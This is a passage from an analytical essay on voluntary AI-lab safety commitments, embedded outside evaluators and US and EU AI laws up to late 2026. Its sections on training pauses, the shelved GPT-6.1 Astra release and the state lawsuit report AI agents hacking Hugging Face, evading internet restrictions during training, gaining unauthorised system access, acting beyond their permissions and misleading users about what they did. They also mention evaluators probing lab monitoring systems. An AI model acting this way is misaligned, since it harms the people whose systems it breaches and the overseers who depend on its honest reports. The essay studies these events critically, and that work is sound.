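The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%, although Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models.

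Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score across three indicators was 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. The other 11 companies scored zero, though some of them had few advanced models to protect.

A company could have kept its promise and still scored low, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its models, which probably explains some of the zeros for model-weight security.

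High scores, by contrast, can overstate how well a company kept its commitments. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that each company would control its own score. Leike's complaint and the reports about his team's computing power therefore couldn't count against OpenAI, which had the highest score. A company can earn the point for advancing safety research by publishing some, even if it gave its safety researchers a fraction of what it had promised them. The scores also can't show whether companies would have done these things without the commitments.

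Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suit the company making them, and let the public check the results. OpenAI's 20% promise was more specific than most, but nobody outside the company could see how it allocated its computing power. Of the four promises followed here, OpenAI's had the most exact number and ended soonest.

### What a revisable promise is worth

| Commitment | Who could change it | How it ended | Reason the company gave |
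|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ban on military use, 2014 | Probably Google and the founders together | It lapsed by 2025, with no public cancellation | No specific reason for ending it; Hassabis later defended military work because the world had become more dangerous |
| Google's bans on weapons and surveillance, 2018 | Google | The company deleted them openly after six years and eight months | Global competition, and the need for democracies to lead |
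| OpenAI's 20% of compute, 2023 | OpenAI's management | OpenAI reportedly never delivered it, and broke up the team after ten months | None for the shortfall |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | The company replaced it openly after two years and five months | Stopping alone wouldn't help while rivals continued |

These companies gave up little when they made their promises. In 2014, DeepMind had almost nothing that an army would want to buy. Google wrote its principles after giving up a $9 million contract, and Anthropic promised to pause when its models were far from needing the hardest safeguards. A company that accepts a limit under these conditions reveals very little about what it will do when the limit interferes with its plans. The later pressure on these promises came mostly from competitors and governments, and the insiders who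 had won the promises had little influence over either.

The four cases are also a biased sample, because people write about broken promises more than kept ones. Anthropic kept the two red lines in its Pentagon contract in the same week that it dropped its pause pledge, even though it faced heavier pressure to give up the red lines. Its leaders still believed in the red lines but no longer believed in the pledge. That is a good reason to trust its present leaders on surveillance, but not a reason to trust their successors.

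Revisable promises can still prevent some harm. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, has published a promise not to sell models for choosing targets, and would lose staff and customers worth 5 to the company if it withdrew the promise. It will turn down a sale worth 3 that it would otherwise have made, but accept one worth 10. The more strongly people would react to a withdrawal, the larger the sales the promise can prevent. When Google deleted its prohibitions in 2025, the reaction was evidently mild enough for the company to tolerate.

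A public promise is also useful because employees can see when the company withdraws it, as Google did long before it signed the classified deal. An employee deciding in advance what would make her resign could choose such a withdrawal, rather than a contract she may never be allowed to read. She would then be acting while the company could still change course. She would have to read the replacement text first, because otherwise her condition could force her to resign over a sensible revision. The warning also depends on the promise being public, and DeepMind's ethics board and OpenAI's computing budget could fail without anyone outside the companies noticing.

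A promise that a company can drop overnight can also do harm, especially when people rely on it heavily. Wang and colleagues point out that a public commitment may make a company seem to be doing a great deal when it has changed nothing. Some people took jobs at Anthropic believing it would stop if it had to, and a legislator who believed the same might have seen less need for a law.

Larkfield could reduce this problem by promising not to change its policy without ninety days' public notice. That would give staff time to organise and customers time to leave before the new version applied. Google's employees learned of the 2025 deletion after it had happened. But Larkfield could also delete the notice period, unless the promise was in a contract with someone who would object.

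## What insiders obtain without binding terms

AI companies made several cautious decisions in 2026 without promising to repeat them. Google left a Pentagon drone contest, OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic gave outside investigators desks in its offices. People who defend staying can cite these decisions, but the companies also faced hacking incidents, lawsuits and competitors that year, and some of those pressures might have led to the same decisions without any insider's help.

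### The drone-swarm contest

After an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million drone-swarm contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into digital instructions for the drones, according to The Next Web. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google was among the successful applicants when it told the government of its decision on 11 February. Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

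Neither explanation mentions ethics, but there is some reason to think the review mattered. Bloomberg revealed the withdrawal more than two months later, so Google doesn't seem to have been looking for praise. According to a secondhand account by Parameter, the decision also frustrated several employees on the project, which suggests they wanted to continue. Turner's campaign is an unlikely cause, because *Why I left Google DeepMind* dates his first message to Dean, which concerned immigration enforcement, to only two days before the withdrawal. If insiders caused the withdrawal, they were probably reviewers following a company procedure.

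Google gave up little by leaving, since even the whole prize would have been small for a company its size. OpenAI, xAI and Palantir had also advanced, so the Pentagon could still get its technology. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, during its dispute over autonomous weapons. Anthropic may have thought that a swarm under a person's spoken commands didn't cross its red line. If Google's reviewers did reject the project on ethical grounds, they were stricter in this case than Anthropic, which had firmer public limits.

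Google made no known promise to stay out of similar work. In April, it signed the classified deal that gives it no veto over how the Pentagon uses Gemini. The Pentagon could argue that a swarm with a human commander satisfies the deal's wording on "appropriate human oversight", so it might use Gemini for work that Google's reviewers had turned down.

### The training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in summer 2026 after their models took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an early case. Employees trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then let some employees use it again.

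In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, published in September, and an August report by Axios. In September, an agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India, and said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards.

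Anthropic had similar trouble when three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company stopped outside cybersecurity testing. For several weeks, it also paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings where models practise tasks), according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It has since resumed outside testing with new controls, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports.

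The incidents explain most of this, because even a company with no interest in safety would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop its agents from hacking other people's computers. Safety staff probably influenced how long the pauses lasted and what changed before work resumed, but there is no public evidence that they had to persuade reluctant managers. The companies could also end the pauses whenever they chose. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, which nobody outside the company can measure.

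### The shelved release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of what testers can achieve. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it confirmed that it wouldn't. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. She also cited how the model reported on its own work.

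In one test, the model tried to use a tool or service without the necessary permission. It was also more likely than its predecessor to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI had designed it to work more independently and not give up easily, and Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) links the failures to that improvement.

The people who ran these tests gave OpenAI its stated reason for withholding the model. They didn't need to threaten to resign or, as far as the public knows, win an argument. But the results reached managers when releasing the model would have been unusually hard to defend. OpenAI had admitted that its agents interacted improperly with services of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). It had also apologised for how it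 handled a breach of an Australian health database. Two days after the cancellation, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before, as Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work either, so the product team may have agreed with the safety team. The same results might not have stopped the release if OpenAI had been months behind a competitor and had nothing else to sell.

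These pressures gave OpenAI reasons to act on bad results, but without the tests it might have learned of the problem from its customers. The decision covers only this version of the model, and Origo notes that OpenAI can train the same base further and build later models from it. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and it could change its mind about any of these.

### From "Pacing the Frontier" to outside evaluators

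On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and his first step was to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. His essay's title echoes "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. The letter may well have influenced him, but the similar wording doesn't show that it changed his mind.

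CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points to another possible influence on Amodei's essay. He wrote it after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken about AI as a threat to human existence. If they influenced him, the essay is better evidence for leaving and explaining why than for staying. But he had been warning about AI for years, so he may have needed little persuading.

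Sam Altman quickly pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

Before Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had already given some outsiders access, and they could criticise the company in public. According to METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the size and framing of a survey the report relied on. Amodei's essay promised outsiders much wider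 access.

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish.

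On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. This account of their terms relies on summaries in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

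| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people, in place by mid-October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI can withhold information on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
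| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses whom Apollo can speak to | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions and no results on internal-only models can appear |

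METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to that. thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also cannot read the internal messages in which staff discuss their work, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Head Topics' copy of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

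The programme is probably partly a response to the summer's incidents and to the White House accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI over its safety record that same week. The lawsuit can't have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had been negotiating it since at least October.

Some insiders tried to hold OpenAI to the original pledge. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher there, asked colleagues why the company was haggling with evaluators over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. He says nobody had a good answer. In October, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and one of the others,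 Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may discourage the remaining staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators OpenAI has just invited in.

METR's right to publish may be binding while its agreement with Anthropic lasts, since Anthropic can't remove a finding it dislikes. But the arrangement is voluntary, and this kind of access can easily lapse. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the institute had tested earlier models.

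Evaluators who want a company to invite them back also have a reason to be lenient. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected which redactions it contested. Thomson described a similar trap among officials who kept quiet to preserve their influence. Accenture, another of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that firms with significant commercial ties to a lab shouldn't do this work.

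### If the testers and reviewers left

A tester can change a decision by finding a flaw, even if managers wouldn't mind losing her. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, plans ten releases, two of which have a dangerous flaw, and its managers hold back any model that testers show to be unsafe. If the present team finds 90% of such flaws, Larkfield would release 0.2 dangerous models on average. If the team resigns and its replacements find 60%, that rises to 0.8. But if managers ignore the results, Larkfield releases both flawed models whoever does the testing. OpenAI's testers therefore have a better case for staying after September than before it, because managers acted on their results at least once.

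OpenAI has also lost many safety staff, and its record offers some evidence of what happens after they leave. It broke up its superalignment team in 2024, and it moved the head of its preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks, to other work less than a year after announcing the team. Other safety leaders left or changed roles, and in December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αναζητά νέο Επικεφαλής Ετοιμότητας*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI employees were worried about the speed of releases and lacked time to complete tests properly.

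The departures may have made it easier to rush the tests, but competition could have caused both, by pushing OpenAI to release faster and driving out people who objected. After the departures, the company still had staff who could find what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and managers who acted on it, so losing well-known safety leaders evidently didn't end safety testing there. Nobody can tell what a stronger team would have caught in the meantime.

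When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. DeepSeek may have run some privately, but outsiders had no published results to check. Anyone could download the model, so the company couldn't have recalled it if users had found a serious danger.

Outside evaluators could replace some of the people who leave, but they have trouble seeing everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Outside evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI had already put its long-running model through its existing tests when people inside the company discovered the model's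 failures by using it every day. An evaluator with a fixed list of tests and six weeks on site could easily have missed them.

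## Where binding commitments have come from

People who disagree about whether to stay at a frontier lab can still agree that good intentions aren't enough. Turner concluded from his campaign that people with ethical motives don't "reliably" stand firm, and he wants binding contracts, independent auditors and legislation. Carlsmith, who chose to join Anthropic, hopes the company will use its credibility to support regulation. An insider who can't maintain a limit by herself may help create one that lasts after she leaves.

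State officials negotiated some of the existing binding limits on AI companies, legislators enacted others, and Anthropic's founders designed the limits on their own company. Insiders and former insiders contributed to most of these limits, but outside Anthropic, someone else made the final decision.

### OpenAI's agreement with two states

The 2023 board crisis at OpenAI started the company's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and two state attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, had the power to challenge it. Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes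 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She could therefore act for people who would normally have no standing to sue.

In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta let the plan proceed in October, after OpenAI accepted their conditions. Bonta's conditions are in a signed agreement (California Department of Justice, 2025) that ends only if both sides consent in writing. The San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute over it.

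| Condition | Who can enforce it | How OpenAI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee, by ordering a halt; the attorneys general, if OpenAI ignores the condition | By changing the committee's authority, after telling the attorney general |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | The nonprofit, by removing directors; the attorneys general | By amending the company's charter, at the risk of a lawsuit |
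| The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The nonprofit; the attorneys general | The nonprofit could give up the shares that carry this right, after 21 days' notice to California |
| Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board | The attorneys general | By agreement with them |

These conditions are binding, but for some changes Bonta has only a right to advance notice. He couldn't veto a change of control, although 21 days' notice would give him time to sue.

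Many safety-minded staff want someone to have the power to halt a release, and OpenAI's safety committee has it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements therefore added little to its authority but made that authority harder for OpenAI to take away. Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, so outsiders can't tell how willing it is to use its power.

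The nonprofit also had less control than it appeared to. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that the nonprofit's and the company's boards were identical at the time except for Kolter. To dismiss the company's directors, most of the nonprofit's directors would have had to dismiss themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, was more hopeful, noting that the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to its mission, which gives the attorneys general a continuing way to intervene.

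However, they have to want to intervene. In May 2026, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, which couldn't enforce the agreement itself, asked Bonta to revisit it, citing new evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two claims under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. He alleged that OpenAI had misled the public about its safety and tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants,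 the penalties would total only $400,000.

A court order could affect OpenAI much more. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

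### What former employees contributed

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Markov, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that nonprofit control was essential to the company's mission and that its leaders had used it to recruit staff. Later that month, another former employee, Page Hedley, helped organise "Not for Private Gain", an open letter urging the attorneys general to block the restructuring. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

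The letter's timing suggests it may have helped. But Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, after reading news of the plan, and her office says she and Bonta prompted OpenAI's reversal. The former employees could tell officials what the company had promised its recruits, which an outside lawyer couldn't have known first-hand, but they had no power to make OpenAI keep those promises.

They also lost much of what they wanted. The attorneys general didn't block the restructuring, and OpenAI removed the limits on investors' profits that could have sent enormous sums to the nonprofit. The nonprofit instead received a 26% stake, with the possibility of more. Hedley saw two "silver linings": the committee's power to halt releases and the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions.

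### Four laws

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most powerful models. The table gives one duty from each.

| Law | A duty that binds developers | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
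| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State attorney general | 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |

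The EU's maximum fine is much larger than California's. If Larkfield, the invented lab, had revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU could fine it up to $600 million. California's maximum fine for one violation would be less than half an hour's revenue, although Larkfield might care more about the publicity than the fine.

California's SB 53 makes a company's own safety framework enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer also can't make materially false statements about its compliance. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but some weren't reporting enough. The insiders who drafted those frameworks therefore helped supply the law's central requirement, which is good evidence for staying.

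SB 53 requires a company to follow its current framework, but the company can still adopt a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't prevent changes like Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which came less than two months after the law took effect.

SB 53 also covers fewer incidents than its supporters might have hoped. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Except in some cases where a model deceives its developer, companies must report an incident only after a risk on that scale has caused death, injury or harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face didn't meet the reporting threshold.

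None of the four laws would have given Google's staff the limits they wanted in the company's Pentagon contract. SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the EU law exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three state laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company can follow those rules and still sell its models for uses its staff oppose.

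Illinois goes further than the other states on outside checks. From 2028, auditors with no financial conflicts must assess whether each large developer is substantially complying with the law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks. Companies must publish a redacted report and send it to the state, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

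### Whistleblowers and the "Right to Warn"

In June 2024, shortly after the public learned about OpenAI's restrictive exit papers, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they mostly cover illegal conduct, and many dangerous things an AI company might do were legal.

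They asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks or punish people for it.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Current and former employees could discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks publicly after other channels had failed.

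SB 53 bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks, even if the company hasn't broken the law. Larger developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can make the company pay her legal fees, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

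The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer at Larkfield who works on making training cheaper might not qualify, even if she discovered that a colleague had hidden a bad test result. Other whistleblower laws might still protect her if the company had done something illegal.

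SB 53's protection also depends on who receives the report. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company who can deal with the problem, but doesn't give the same protection to someone who tells a journalist or an outside evaluator. So it probably wouldn't protect the kind of communication that Balesni and Korbak believe led OpenAI to fire them in October. The fourth principle in the 2024 letter would have come closer to protecting it.

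When the letter came out, California legislators were already considering SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill that included protections for AI whistleblowers. The signers may have strengthened the case for these protections by showing why someone who knew about a danger might keep quiet. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, while most of the former employees used their names.

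### Lobbying against the laws

Staff who want regulation can ask their employer to stop opposing it, which should be an easier concession than giving up a government contract. But in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

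More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter that September asking Governor Gavin Newsom to approve the bill. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also wrote to California politicians criticising OpenAI's opposition to it. Newsom vetoed the bill, saying it focused on the largest models without considering how people used them. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

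The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. SB 53 didn't include the audits. Legislators had weakened it after industry lobbying, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI raised concerns and pressed for an approach compatible with federal or European rules. Wiener took the companies' objections as a sign that the law was "actually doing something".

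Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, publicly criticised how the company treated a supporter of the law. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that had worked on SB 53, said OpenAI had subpoenaed him for his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Musk's side in the restructuring lawsuit. Achiam wrote that the situation didn't "seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

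Achiam's criticism hurt OpenAI's credibility somewhat, but there is no sign that it changed the company's lobbying. The 2024 letter had a similar weakness. Its signers gave Newsom a different view from their employers', but didn't say they would leave if those employers kept opposing the bill. Legislators could still hear from the staff directly, without the staff having to persuade their managers first. That may be why Wiener could keep working on the idea after the companies helped defeat his first bill.

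### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders tried to bind their own company by designing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds special shares that let it elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this provision as a safeguard in case the new arrangement went wrong, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. But investors could also use it to get around the trust. After Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, their ability to do so depends partly on how many votes the new shareholders have.

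The trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, so it can fill seats. Overruling Anthropic's founders on something expensive would be a harder test, and its directors are not publicly known to have done that, even over the Pentagon's demand or the promise to pause.

The trust nevertheless shows what insiders can do when they control a company early. The founders had worked at OpenAI and left before they designed the trust. Unlike Hassabis, they didn't have to persuade a reluctant parent company. Few other insiders could copy them, because a researcher who joins an established lab doesn't have that control and has no special shares to give away.

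### The White House accord

The agreement signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has far less force. Its signers were Amodei, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the document was described as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles". The companies promised "robust internal controls", but the agreement is voluntary, so they face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

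Under the accord, companies could start using outside auditors immediately, while Illinois won't require audits until 2028. The accord also includes companies whose leaders have shown less interest in regulation than Amodei. But the 2023 White House commitments had no system for monitoring compliance, which Wang and colleagues identified as a central flaw. The companies had said they would follow those commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. Voluntary commitments can be useful until a law takes effect, but they can also give legislators a reason to think a law is unnecessary.

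In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to discourage state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal California's SB 53, but Congress could pass a law that overrides it.

### Leaving to speak, or knowing what to say

Former insiders may have influenced these rules because leaving freed them to speak, or because officials valued what they had learned inside. The "Right to Warn" signatures support the first explanation, since OpenAI's current employees were unwilling to give their names. The brief in Musk's lawsuit supports the second. It argued that OpenAI should remain under nonprofit control, and only people who had worked there could describe from experience how its leaders had used the promise of nonprofit control to recruit them.

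Most of these people needed both to have worked at an AI company and to have left it. Saunders could tell a US Senate subcommittee about OpenAI in September 2024 because he had worked there, and he had less to lose by criticising it publicly because he had left. Officials also need information from current employees, since someone who left a company in 2024 has little first-hand knowledge of its 2026 models, so it doesn't follow that every safety-minded employee should resign. Better whistleblower protection would let more of those who stay provide this information without giving up their jobs.

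Warnings from insiders have continued to reach officials. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). That month, Bonta and other attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers, citing "warnings from insiders" and recent safety incidents at several labs (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The incidents may have mattered more, because officials don't have to trust a former employee's judgement to see that a company's AI agents have broken into someone else's computers.
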